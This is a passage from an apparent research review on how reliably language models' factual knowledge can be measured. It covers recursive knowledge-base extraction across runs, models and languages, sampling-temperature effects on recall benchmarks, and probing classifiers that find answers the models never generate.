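| The name was there in a slightly different form | 5 | "God Marduk" and "Marduk" |
| The model classified it as a literal | 2 | "god of wisdom" |

A quarter of these names appeared in another form, compared with about one in seven by the embedding measure. The 0.95 threshold probably misses some rewordings, though 20 names are too few to estimate how many.

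GPT-4.1-mini surely still knew of Yahweh in the second run, but the name is absent because nothing in that run led to a question about him. An unanswered closed-book question at least shows that the model failed when asked. A name missing from a recursive extraction is weaker evidence, because the model may never have been asked about it.

Different wording can also prevent a run from reaching an entity. The god Tishpak was missing from the second run, where the city that had led to him appeared as "Eshnunna" instead of "City of Eshnunna". The program treated these names as separate entities, and the triples for the shorter name did not mention him.

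### Popular names and long answers

Well-known entities were more likely to turn up again. Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. In the Babylon runs, the Jaccard similarity rose from 0.22 for entities absent from Wikidata to 0.51 for the most popular quarter of those in it, and the share of matches rose from 48.7% to 72.3%. In the DAX 40 runs, the share of matches peaked at 81.1% in the second most popular quarter and fell to 78% in the most popular.

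The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact values. According to the description of the method, each popularity group from one run was compared with the complete list from another. But if the two runs' complete lists were of similar size, a group with at most a quarter of one run's names could reach a similarity of only about 0.25, even if every name matched, so the figure of 0.51 must have been calculated some other way.

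One likely reason for the trend is that more routes lead to popular entities. Suppose that each link on a route has a probability of 0.8 of appearing in another run. An entity three links from Hammurabi then has a probability of about 0.51 of turning up if only one route leads to it, and about 0.88 if three independent three-link routes do.

That explains why a popular name reappears, but the facts about it can still change. All ten Babylon runs began with the same request about Hammurabi at temperature 0, and the number of triples in the answer ranged from 14 to 40. The average Jaccard similarity between pairs of answers, calculated from the counts of triples they shared, was about 0.23. Branching can't explain these differences because this was the first request in every run, but the rounding differences described in the previous section could. Answers about the less famous Ereshkigal were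 more stable, with the same ten triples in at least seven of the ten runs. Longer lists probably give a model more chances to diverge.

Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. Of the answers, 52 contained about 21 triples each and 32 contained about 38. The average overlap among the shorter answers was 0.67. The model seems to have had two typical answer lengths for this question, so two runs could differ by about 17 triples without any change in what it knew.

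These differences add up over a whole run. The ten unchanged Babylon runs produced 53,320 distinct triples, although an average run contained only 11,671. Only 1,160 triples appeared in all ten runs, about a tenth of an average run. Another 32,461 appeared in only one, so more than a quarter of an average run appeared in none of the other nine. Exact matching is a strict test for triples, because changing the wording of any of the three parts makes a new one.

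A related problem is that yield counts names, not the things they refer to. Hu and colleagues merged some duplicates after their extraction, but Giordano and Razniewski skipped that step. One of their *Big Bang Theory* runs listed the character Bernadette under five names, including "Bernadette Wolowitz" and "Bernadette Rostenkowski-Wolowitz (wife)". It also listed "Amy and Sheldon start dating" as a named entity.

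### Runs that never finished

Before this study, nobody knew whether a recursive extraction would ever run out of new entities. The large GPT-4o-mini extraction had stopped at the tenth layer because the researchers set that limit. All 30 GPT-4.1-mini runs with unchanged settings finished on their own, within about three hours. So did every run with a different seed entity or at temperature 1.

Results for other models were mixed. The next table gives averages for the Babylon runs, or totals after 96 hours for models that did not finish.

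| Model | Runs finished | Entities | Triples | Deepest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 | 21 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 16,550 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million | 24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million | 25 |

The unfinished runs failed in several ways. Llama 4 Scout returned Wikidata-style codes such as "Q768509" as entities, and many of the codes were invented. It also went off topic to Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. DeepSeek-R1 classified "section of Babylon" as a named entity. Teuken often broke the required output format. It also kept adding a syllable to a king's name, as in "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and each longer version entered the queue as a new entity.

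The 440,000 entities are not good evidence that Llama 4 Scout knows more about Babylon than GPT-4.1-mini does, because Giordano and Razniewski considered most of the extra triples hallucinations. They suspected that the models produced more text because they lacked knowledge, or got stuck in repetitive loops, as language models sometimes do, but they did not test either explanation.

Whether a run on one topic can finish depends on how well the model follows instructions as well as on what it knows, because it must return an empty list for anything outside the topic. Even GPT-4.1-mini interpreted the topic's limits generously. One of its runs on the "ancient city of Babylon" included the Valley of the Kings, which is in Egypt, and the Greek island of Samos. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore be about where the topic ends.

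Language mattered too, even with GPT-4.1-mini. The runs in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours, mostly because the model kept producing longer versions of names it had already given. In Italian, "governo di Elam" (government of Elam) led to "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese" (government of Elam during the Babylonian period). The amount of web text in a language doesn't seem to explain the difference, since English, Spanish and Russian have a lot of it and their runs finished. The correlation between the number of entities and the amount of web text in each language was weak and not statistically significant. Each language was run only once, so it's unclear whether a second Italian run would have finished.

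Because the Babylon runs ended after about 20 layers, Giordano and Razniewski suggest that a larger extraction with no set topic that stops at layer $n$ should have completed every subject it reached by layer $n-20$. By that rule, the ten layers of the GPT-4o-mini extraction were too few to guarantee a complete account of anything as broad as Babylon. The rule assumes that subjects stay separate even when no prompt confines the model to one of them, which the study did not test. Giordano and Razniewski also point out that the whole extraction could run forever if the model kept inventing entities for a single subject.

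### Does temperature make a difference?

The main results for Babylon are in the next table. The first row repeats the unchanged runs as a rerun baseline.

| What varied | Jaccard | Matches at 0.95 | Cosine similarity | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3% | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Seed entity | 0.33 | 57.9% | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Temperature (1 instead of 0) | 0.32 | 57.2% | 0.89 | 0.08 |
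| Model | 0.27 | 49.7% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Language | 0.01 | 21.8% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Language, after translation into English | 0.06 | 28.1% | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Giordano and Razniewski call the method highly robust to both seed entity and temperature, and the rows for the two look almost the same. However, only the seed-entity row compares runs with different settings. Each of its ten runs started from a different entity, while all ten runs in the temperature row used temperature 1. No figure compares a run at temperature 0 with a run at temperature 1.

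This leaves a gap in the argument. Suppose every run at temperature 0 picked 1,000 names at random from one pool of 2,000, and every run at temperature 1 picked 1,000 at random from a completely different pool of 2,000. Two runs at the same temperature would share about 500 names, giving a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33. Both rows of the table would show 0.33, although the two temperatures had no names in common.

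Such an extreme change is implausible with the same model and prompts. The most likely tokens are still the most likely at temperature 1, so much of what GPT-4.1-mini lists about Babylon is probably the same. But a smaller change is quite possible. For example, runs at temperature 1 might include more obscure or invented names and still agree with one another as often as before. Comparing runs across the two temperatures would settle this, and a later section gives a formula for this comparison.

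In the temperature row, runs at temperature 1 disagree with each other about as much as runs at temperature 0. The baseline makes this less surprising, because unchanged runs already share only half their names and begin to differ at the first answer. If rounding alone makes the runs diverge, random sampling may add little. The result could be very different on a system that reproduces its output exactly at temperature 0, since any disagreement at temperature 1 would then come from sampling.

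The evidence on yield is stronger, because yields at the two temperatures can be compared directly. The runs at temperature 1 produced 1,706 entities on average (standard deviation 146), and the unchanged runs produced 1,670 (standard deviation 202). With ten runs in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference goes from about 130 fewer entities at temperature 1 to about 200 more. Temperature may have changed the yield by a tenth, but probably not by much more. The study did not test temperatures between 0 and 1, or above 1, where unlikely tokens would have come up more often.

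The result for seed entities is more convincing. The runs started from entities including the Hanging Gardens, the Akkadian language, the new year festival Akitu and the minor goddess Tashmetum, yet they agreed as well as if they had all started from Hammurabi. This supports the untested claim by Hu and colleagues that the starting point hardly matters. It makes sense if nearly every starting point soon leads to a few central entities, such as Babylon and Marduk, from which the run can reach the rest. The starting point could still matter if the seed entity has few links to the rest of the topic, or if the topic falls into separate parts.

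### What the model and language figures leave out

Giordano and Razniewski rank the settings by robustness, with model choice in the middle and language at the bottom. For yield, that ranking depends on how they treated unfinished runs. They left the three models that never finished out of the model row, but kept the three unfinished runs in the language row, at the size each had reached when they stopped it. Including the unfinished model runs in the same way would raise the coefficient of variation for models from 0.43 to more than 1.5, well above the 0.90 for language.

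Leaving out the languages in which extraction did not finish makes little difference. The seven in which it finished ranged from 412 entities in Turkish to 6,016 in Russian. If English had its usual yield, the coefficient of variation across these seven would still be about 0.9.

The average similarity of 0.27 between models is also hard to interpret, because the study does not state whether it includes comparisons of a model with itself. Three models finished two runs each, which gives 15 pairs of runs, and three of those pairs come from the same model. If the average includes these three pairs and they scored 0.33, as GPT-4.1-mini's unchanged runs did, then pairs of different models averaged about 0.25. If both open models instead reproduced their own runs perfectly, the average for different models would be only about 0.14.

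Differences in how many entities the models list, by contrast, lower the Jaccard similarity. Even if all 737 of Llama 3.3's entities were among GPT-4.1-mini's 1,670, the similarity would be just 0.44. A better comparison would also report what share of each model's entities the other one produced.

Across languages, the exact-match score of 0.01 mostly reflects spelling, since the names of people and places differ from one language to another. Translating everything into English raised it only to 0.06, but machine translation adds differences of its own when it turns one foreign name into several English ones. Unequal yields also limit the score. Turkish had 412 entities and Italian 11,759, so their similarity could not exceed 0.04. But other pairs were much closer in size, and Polish and Arabic could have reached 0.79, so unequal yields alone can't explain the low average.

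The share of matches was 21.8% before translation and 28.1% after it, which is the best evidence that the content really differed between languages. But these figures are not directly comparable with the 58.3% for unchanged runs, because Giordano and Razniewski used a different embedding model for multilingual comparisons, and a cosine similarity of 0.95 may be easier or harder to reach with it. They could have avoided this by scoring the unchanged English runs with the multilingual model too.

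The study also has no rerun baseline for any language except English. If two Turkish runs agreed with each other less than two English runs do, some of the disagreement between Turkish and Polish would not come from the change of language. This seems unlikely to explain the whole drop from 58% to 28%, but the study can't show how much of the drop comes from language.

### Keeping only what several runs agree on

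Keeping only what several runs have in common can make the extraction more stable. Giordano and Razniewski divided nine of the unchanged Babylon runs into three groups of three and kept the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group. This left 689, 564 and 671 entities. The share of matches between these shorter lists was 75%, up from 58.3% for single runs, and the average cosine similarity rose from 0.89 to 0.94.

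Intersecting the runs takes three times the computation and discards more than 60% of the entities in an average run. Some of the discarded entities will be inventions, but others will be real but obscure ones that the model lists only occasionally, and these may be the most interesting for a study of rare knowledge. Intersecting may also mainly select popular entities, since the most popular quarter accounted for 72.3% of matches even without it.

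For the knowledge bases they released, Giordano and Razniewski used a looser rule and kept every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. This left 12,738 triples for Babylon, slightly more than an average single run produced. They chose three because, as the threshold rises, the number of surviving triples falls steeply up to that point and more slowly afterwards. This balances size against stability reasonably well, but it doesn't take into account whether the triples are correct.

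They didn't measure truth because Hu and colleagues had already done so. However, those measurements came from other models and from extractions without a topic, and they varied widely. On samples of about 20,000 entities per model, web searches confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. The accuracy of the Babylon knowledge bases could fall inside or outside that range. The study also can't show whether temperature 1 led to more errors.

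Larger extractions, such as the encyclopedia of more than a million articles that LLMpedia generated with GPT-5-mini, make it more important to know whether repeated claims are more likely to be true. The ten Babylon runs would make this easy to test. Someone could check a few hundred of the 1,160 triples that appeared in every run against outside sources, and do the same for a few hundred of the 32,461 that appeared only once. If the first group were much more accurate, rerunning an extraction would be a way to filter out errors. If both groups were equally accurate, keeping only the repeated triples would throw away thousands of correct facts.

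## Changing the temperature on single factual questions: two studies that seem to disagree

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference to how much GPT-4.1-mini listed about Babylon. Single closed-book questions are a simpler test of temperature, but the two main studies seem to disagree. Fastowski and colleagues found that some small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy as the temperature rose. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions and found that the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in each of four models.

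### An older finding of no effect

Later papers often cite *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) for the view that temperature doesn't matter. Renze and Guven gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions. They sampled ten answers to each question at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and no model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question exam, with the same overall result.

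But when they raised GPT-3.5's temperature above 1, its text became incoherent and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6. Fastowski and colleagues cite the paper as showing no significant effect from 0 to 1.6 and present their own results as a contrast, so part of the disagreement comes from a misreading.

Even between 0 and 1, the evidence for no effect is weaker than it looks. Renze and Guven used a test (Kruskal–Wallis) that treats the eleven temperatures as eleven unrelated groups of questions, although they asked the same questions at every temperature. Some questions are much harder than others, and that variation hides small changes. If the groups had been unrelated and temperature had no effect, the test statistic would have averaged about 10. For seven of the nine models it was below 4. Such a test could easily miss a small, steady decline, and Renze and Guven mention a gradual,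 non-significant decline in most models.

### Starting from correct answers

Fastowski and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion. They took questions from SQuAD (based mostly on Wikipedia), TriviaQA (a quiz collection) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). For each model and question set, they collected 1,000 questions that the model answered exactly right at temperature 0. They then sampled ten answers to each question at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2, for a total of 1.5 million answers. Each prompt included two example questions with short answers, and the models could generate at most five tokens.

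Accuracy fell steadily in every model and question set. Since each model had initially answered all its questions correctly, a loss of more than 60% means that fewer than four answers in ten were still right. The two Llama models lost the most accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen model lost less.

For each fact, the researchers recorded the *breaking temperature*, the lowest temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers were right. Suppose the most likely candidate is correct in the earlier example with candidate probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its probability is 51% at temperature 1.6 and 49% at 1.8, so with enough samples the fact's breaking temperature would be 1.8.

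Ten samples per temperature are not really enough, though. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, four or fewer of its ten answers will be right about 17% of the time. Even if that chance stays the same across five temperatures, there is about a 60% chance that the score will fall below half at one or more of them. Treating the first dip below half as the point where a fact "breaks" therefore makes facts look more fragile than they are.

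### The Factual Robustness Score

Fastowski and colleagues combine the breaking temperature with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. They calculate it at each position of the original answer from the ten most likely tokens, then average over the positions. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all ten are equally likely. The three candidates above have an entropy of 0.39.

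Entropy and breaking temperature are related, but only loosely. The correlation between them averaged −0.48 for most models and was −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers take this as a reason to use both. With entropy $H$, breaking temperature $t_b$ and a number $d$ that sets how heavily uncertainty counts, the Factual Robustness Score (FRS) is

$$f = (1-H)^d\,(t_b+1) - \frac{H}{t_b+1}, \qquad \text{FRS} = \frac{f+1}{f+2}$$

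If a fact has entropy 0.2 and a breaking temperature of 1, and $d$ is 1, then $f = 0.8 \times 2 - 0.2/2 = 1.5$, and the score is $2.5/3.5$, or 0.71. In the next table, the entropy stays at 0.2 and only the breaking temperature changes.

| Breaking temperature | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 0.77 |
| Did not break by 2.0 | 1 |

The jump in the last row comes from a rule outside the formula. The researchers did not test temperatures above 2, so they set the score to 1 for every fact that had not broken by then. A fact that does break scores at most 0.8, even with an entropy of 0. Two facts with almost identical results can therefore score at least 0.2 apart if, at temperature 2, the model answers one correctly four times out of ten and the other five times.

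The average score therefore limits how many facts could have broken. The larger Qwen model averaged 0.935. If a share $u$ of its facts never broke, the rest scored at most 0.8 each, so the average could be at most $u + 0.8(1-u)$. For that to reach 0.935, $u$ must be at least 67.5%.

The averages for $d = 50$ allow a rougher estimate for every model. At that setting, even an entropy of 0.1 makes the first term of $f$ nearly zero, so most broken facts score near 0.5, while unbroken facts still score 1. The last column assumes every broken fact scored exactly 0.5.

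| Model | Average, $d=1$ | Average, $d=50$ | Estimated share that never broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.761 | 0.587 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.812 | 0.663 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.855 | 0.740 | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.923 | 0.875 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.935 | 0.878 | 76% |

If these estimates are about right, the facts that broke averaged between 0.69 and 0.73 at $d = 1$ in all five models. Nearly all of the difference between the models' scores would then come from how many facts survived to temperature 2, so the percentage of facts that survived would have been almost as informative.

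The researchers also compared each model's 1,000 highest-scoring facts with its 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. Numbers and places tended to be in the upper group (up to 72.9% of numbers and 64.9% of places), and names of people and groups did worst. The researchers suggest that names are fragile because they take more tokens. If each token had a 90% chance of being right, a one-token answer would be right 90% of the time and a four-token name only 66%. If so, the result reflects the length of the answers more than how well models know people.

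### Facts with two accounts

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called ElephantBench from facts that sources disagree about. They started with web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, since those pages contain more rare facts. They had a model look for pairs of pages that contradicted each other, and another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote questions about 4,127 of these contradictions. After automated checks against independent sources and a human review, 1,094 questions remained.

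One asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which sources give as August 26 or August 27, 1910. She was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th. The prompt tells the model to state every value it remembers if reputable sources disagree, and to say so if it doesn't know. An answer with both dates counts as complete recall, one date as partial recall, and neither as failed recall. An answer that includes a wrong date alongside the right ones also counts as failed recall.

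GPT-5.6-Sol graded the answers and was also one of the 32 models tested, so it could have favored its own answers. However, its grades matched those of human annotators on 90 to 93% of the answers from four models, and it ranked only fifth.

Pan and colleagues ran the whole benchmark on four open models at temperatures 0 and 1, keeping everything else the same. The last column shows the result from their main test, which also used temperature 1 for these models.

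| Model | Complete recall at 0 | Complete recall at 1 | Failed recall at 0 | Failed recall at 1 | Complete recall, main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49% | 22.67% | 23.03% | 24.41% | 22.49% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.93% | 20.66% | 22.67% | 23.03% | 21.02% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.81% | 16.00% | 26.69% | 27.79% | 17.00% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.33% | 11.79% | 30.44% | 29.52% | 11.88% |

The largest change in complete recall, 0.46 points for Gemma 4 31B, amounts to five questions. The paper doesn't offer a rerun baseline, but the last two columns with complete recall at temperature 1 can serve as a rough one. They differ by between 0.09 and 1 point, about as much as the results at the two temperatures do. (The 1-point gap for Qwen3.6-35B may have another cause, because the temperature test counted outputs that failed to generate as failed recall, and the main test may have treated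 them differently.)

### Model size, thinking and the form of the question

Complete recall ranged from 1.4% for Gemma-4-E2B, one of Google's smallest models, to 52.4% for Kimi-K3, an open model with more than a trillion parameters. That gap is more than 100 times the largest temperature effect. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a similar imbalance when models answered from supplied documents. It reports gaps of more than 70 points between the best and worst model, but rarely more than 3 between a model's best and worst temperature. Both comparisons somewhat understate the relative effect of temperature, because the models differ enormously in size while the temperatures stay between 0 and 1.

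Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models recalled much more. Complete recall rose from 1.7% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 32.3% in the 397-billion-parameter model, and failed recall fell from 81.4% to 8.5%. Partial recall also rose, from 17% to 59.2%, so the larger model usually recalled at least one account but often left out the other. But size did not reliably predict recall across families and versions. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had 12.3% complete recall, compared with 10.2% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

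Pan and colleagues also calculate conditional completeness, the share of error-free answers that were complete, as $C/(C+P)$, where $C$ and $P$ are the rates of complete and partial recall. Even for Kimi-K3 it was only 53.7%. An ordinary question with one reference answer would not reveal these partial answers, because a model that gives either of Mother Teresa's dates can pass.

Which account a model leaves out probably depends on its training data. The researchers counted how many documents in a public web collection supported each account. Recall was more complete when more documents supported the less common account, and more partial when more supported the common one. This is only a correlation, and the web collection is a stand-in because the researchers don't know what most of the models were trained on.

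Turning thinking on raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 12.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3.5 models with 9 to 397 billion parameters gained much less, between 0.7 and 4.4 points. Complete recall fell slightly in the two smallest models, by 0.6 points at 2 billion parameters and 0.4 at 4 billion. In one example, the 2-billion-parameter model gave both reported birth years of the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, 1817 and 1818, without thinking, but only 1818 with thinking on. Pan and colleagues suggest that extra deliberation can suppress the less familiar account in small models, but the declines are only seven and four questions, and a rerun alone could produce changes that small.

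The form of the question made no clear difference. Half of the original question drafts named their subject, and the other half described it through clues, such as "the Albanian-born Roman Catholic nun" who founded the Missionaries of Charity. Across eight leading models, complete recall was 0.65 points higher on the questions that named their subject (95% confidence interval −1.05 to 2.31). Four models did better on those questions, and four did better on the ones with clues.

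Pan and colleagues list different temperatures for their 32 models, with 0 for those they reached through a company's interface and 0.6 or 1 for many of the others. If temperature has as little effect as their four-model test suggests, these differences hardly matter for the ranking. But the list includes Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, two of the models whose temperature testers can't always set, so these two may not have run at the temperature the paper lists.

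### Questions that can only get worse

Much of the disagreement over temperature comes from how the researchers chose their questions. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer and 0.4 to a wrong answer on one question, and the reverse on another.

| | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer at 0.6 | 100% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
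| Right answer at 0.4 | 0% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy is 50% at every temperature, although each answer becomes less certain as the temperature rises. Fastowski and colleagues would have kept only the question in the top row, because the model gets the other one wrong at temperature 0. They would have seen accuracy fall from 100% to 60% at temperature 1. ElephantBench would have included both questions and shown no change in average accuracy.

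Measurements on real questions show the same pattern. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, drawing about 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. When a model got a question right at temperature 0, its answers nearly always became less reliable as the temperature rose. On questions it got wrong at 0, its chance of success rose from zero up to some temperature and then fell. For some easy questions, a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong answer. None of these tasks tested recall, but the same reasoning applies to a fact whose right answer comes second in the model's ranking.

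Gains and losses don't have to cancel as they do in the table. Suppose that on each of ten questions a model assigns probability 0.6 to one answer and 0.4 to another, and that the more likely answer is right on six questions, in line with its probability, and the other is right on four. Greedy decoding gets six right. Sampling at temperature 1 gets $6 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.4 = 5.2$ right on average, a loss of eight percentage points. When a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right, sampling lowers accuracy on average unless the model is already certain of its answers. An unselected set of questions should therefore usually show some decline.

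The most useful check is *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), which used 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Cacioli did not restrict the sample to questions the models had answered correctly. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered each question once at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model on both sets. On TriviaQA, the base version of Llama 3 8B dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%.

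So choosing only correct answers exaggerates the decline but can't fully explain it. The exact percentages are less reliable, because a human check showed that Cacioli's automatic grading rejected many correct answers, though he argues that this affected all temperatures alike. He also considers his results consistent with little change at moderate temperatures, which suggests that much of the loss came at the highest temperatures he tested.

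### What happens above temperature 1

With only two possible answers, the more likely one never falls below 50% at any temperature. A correct answer that starts above 50% can fall below it only if the other candidates together overtake it, which can happen at high temperatures when there are many of them. For example, the correct token might start with a probability of 0.99 while 100,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally.

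| Temperature | Chance of the right token |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% |
| 1.3 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 32% |
| 2.0 | 3% |

An equal split is the worst case, and real models spread the remaining probability less evenly. Still, the example shows how a model can fail at temperature 2 on a fact it gets right 99 times out of 100 at temperature 1. The errors would mostly be random tokens, not a rival answer to which the model gives substantial probability. Fastowski and colleagues counted any response that lacked the correct answer as wrong, so their accuracy figures don't separate wrong names from nonsense.

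La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on school mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. In the six fragile models, the share of answers that ran to the length limit or never stated a choice rose by 26 to 78 points, but the share of clearly stated wrong answers did not rise.

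Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which had the steepest losses in the work by Fastowski and colleagues, are both in the fragile group. Much of their drop on factual questions may therefore come from the same breakdown, though text has much less room to break down in a five-token answer than in a chain of reasoning.

Cutting off unlikely tokens restored most of the lost accuracy. In each fragile model on which La Rosa tried several such methods, the best one brought accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 to within six points of accuracy at 0.7. The models could still answer the questions, which weakens the case for treating a low breaking temperature as a sign of a poorly stored fact. His test had only 50 questions per subject, the main MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, and he picked the best method after seeing the results.

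ElephantBench's temperature test avoided this region. The temperature went no higher than 1, and the recommended settings for the two Qwen models and Gemma 4 exclude unlikely tokens by sampling only from the top 20 or 64 tokens and the top 95% of the probability. GPT-OSS-120B had no such limits, yet its complete recall didn't change either, so the limits can't be the only reason for the stable results.

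### Why some models are steadier between 0 and 1

Temperature can also matter below 1, depending on the model. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), ministral-3's success rate on engineering problems fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1, while the rates of two Gemma 4 models barely changed. ElephantBench's temperature test also included the Gemma 4 family, so a test of four other models might have shown a larger effect.

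Training to follow instructions seems to help models stay accurate as temperature rises. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave arithmetic problems to two instruction-tuned models and one base model. The tuned models stayed at about 12% and 30% accuracy from greedy decoding to temperature 1, while the base model fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. This is weak evidence on its own, because the scores are low and the three models are quite different. La Rosa offers a cleaner comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes 3 8B, which another group trained from the same base model. Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro, while Llama lost 38.

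The gap probably comes from how sharply each model concentrates its probabilities, as with the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B. The two models learned most of their facts in the same initial training, so a difference in what they know is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. It is therefore risky to conclude from two models' Factual Robustness Scores that one stores its facts more securely.

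The four models in ElephantBench's temperature test were also larger than nearly all of those that Fastowski and colleagues tested, and they could think before answering. A model that samples an unlikely word early in its thinking can still reach the right answer later, but it has little chance to recover in a five-token answer. Nobody has run the small Llama models on ElephantBench at both temperatures, or the ElephantBench models on short questions up to temperature 2, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the studies' differing results.

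### Equal totals, different answers

The models may have answered different questions correctly at the two temperatures, even though their totals on ElephantBench were stable. Pan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares how many questions changed from complete to incomplete with how many changed the other way. If 50 questions changed in each direction, the test would find no difference.

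The paper's figures even imply that a fair number of results changed between the two temperatures. Gemma 4 31B gave 129 complete answers at temperature 1 and 124 at temperature 0. If only five questions had changed, the p-value would have been about 0.06, but the paper reports at least 0.53 for every model. With a net difference of five, a p-value that high requires at least about 40 changed questions, with roughly 23 answered completely only at temperature 1 and 18 only at temperature 0. At least a sixth of the complete answers at temperature 1 were therefore incomplete or wrong at temperature 0. A second run at temperature 1 might have changed just as many, so temperature may not have caused these changes.

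Other studies have shown this more directly. Renze and Guven found that accuracy on individual problems varied significantly between temperatures on two of their ten problem sets, one from a law school admission test and one from SAT mathematics, while the average stayed about the same. *ClosureBench* (2026), a reasoning test, compared temperature 0 with three runs at temperature 1. Overall accuracy changed by less than a point for four models, but two DeepSeek models lost about 10 and 16 points on a narrower measure of the cases the benchmark was designed to test.

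Measuring complete recall can also miss changes of answer. If a model gives Mother Teresa's birthday as August 26 at temperature 0 and August 27 at temperature 1, ElephantBench records partial recall both times. A higher temperature should produce this kind of switch between two leading candidates, and for most of the models, more than half of the answers were classed as partial recall. Gemma 4 31B recalls much the same number of disputed facts in full at either temperature, but the date it gives for Mother Teresa's birthday may still change.

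## Asking many times, and letting the model think first

A tester who draws many answers to one question needs a rule for turning them into a single result. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions to each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked who married whom, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician, because such answers are hard to guess. Each model gave one greedy answer per question and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. The table shows the average share of questions the models got right under four such rules.

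| Rule | Questions right |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer, picked at random | 13.3% |
| The greedy answer | 21.2% |
| The most common of the 1,000 sampled answers | 22.0% |
| At least one right answer anywhere | 44.3% |

The first two rows compare temperature 1 with greedy decoding on questions the researchers had not selected for being answered correctly. The eight-point loss at temperature 1 is further evidence that sampling makes small models somewhat less accurate on obscure facts.

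The last row would change with the number of answers. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. If that probability is 0.001, a tester will miss the right answer 90% of the time with 100 samples, 37% of the time with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000. After a thousand failures, the answer's probability is probably below about 0.003, but it isn't necessarily zero. The rule also counts lucky guesses, which become more likely with every extra try.

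### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. To test whether the model still held some information about the right answer, Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates and checked how it ranked. They again measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scored higher.

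External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried three: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score comes from a linear classifier applied to the model's activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer.

The relative gap measures how much better the classifier does than the best external score. For the Volvo B58 bus, that score ranked five of the eight pairs correctly and the classifier ranked all eight correctly, a gap of 60%. The classifier did better for every model and every type of question, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was fairly good at checking answers when asked.

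In 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced the reference answer. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%. Random ranking would rarely produce this result, since the reference answer has to outrank many wrong ones. For the questions about spouses, the totals in the paper's grading check imply an average of more than 200 distinct wrong answers per question.

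### What a classifier can prove

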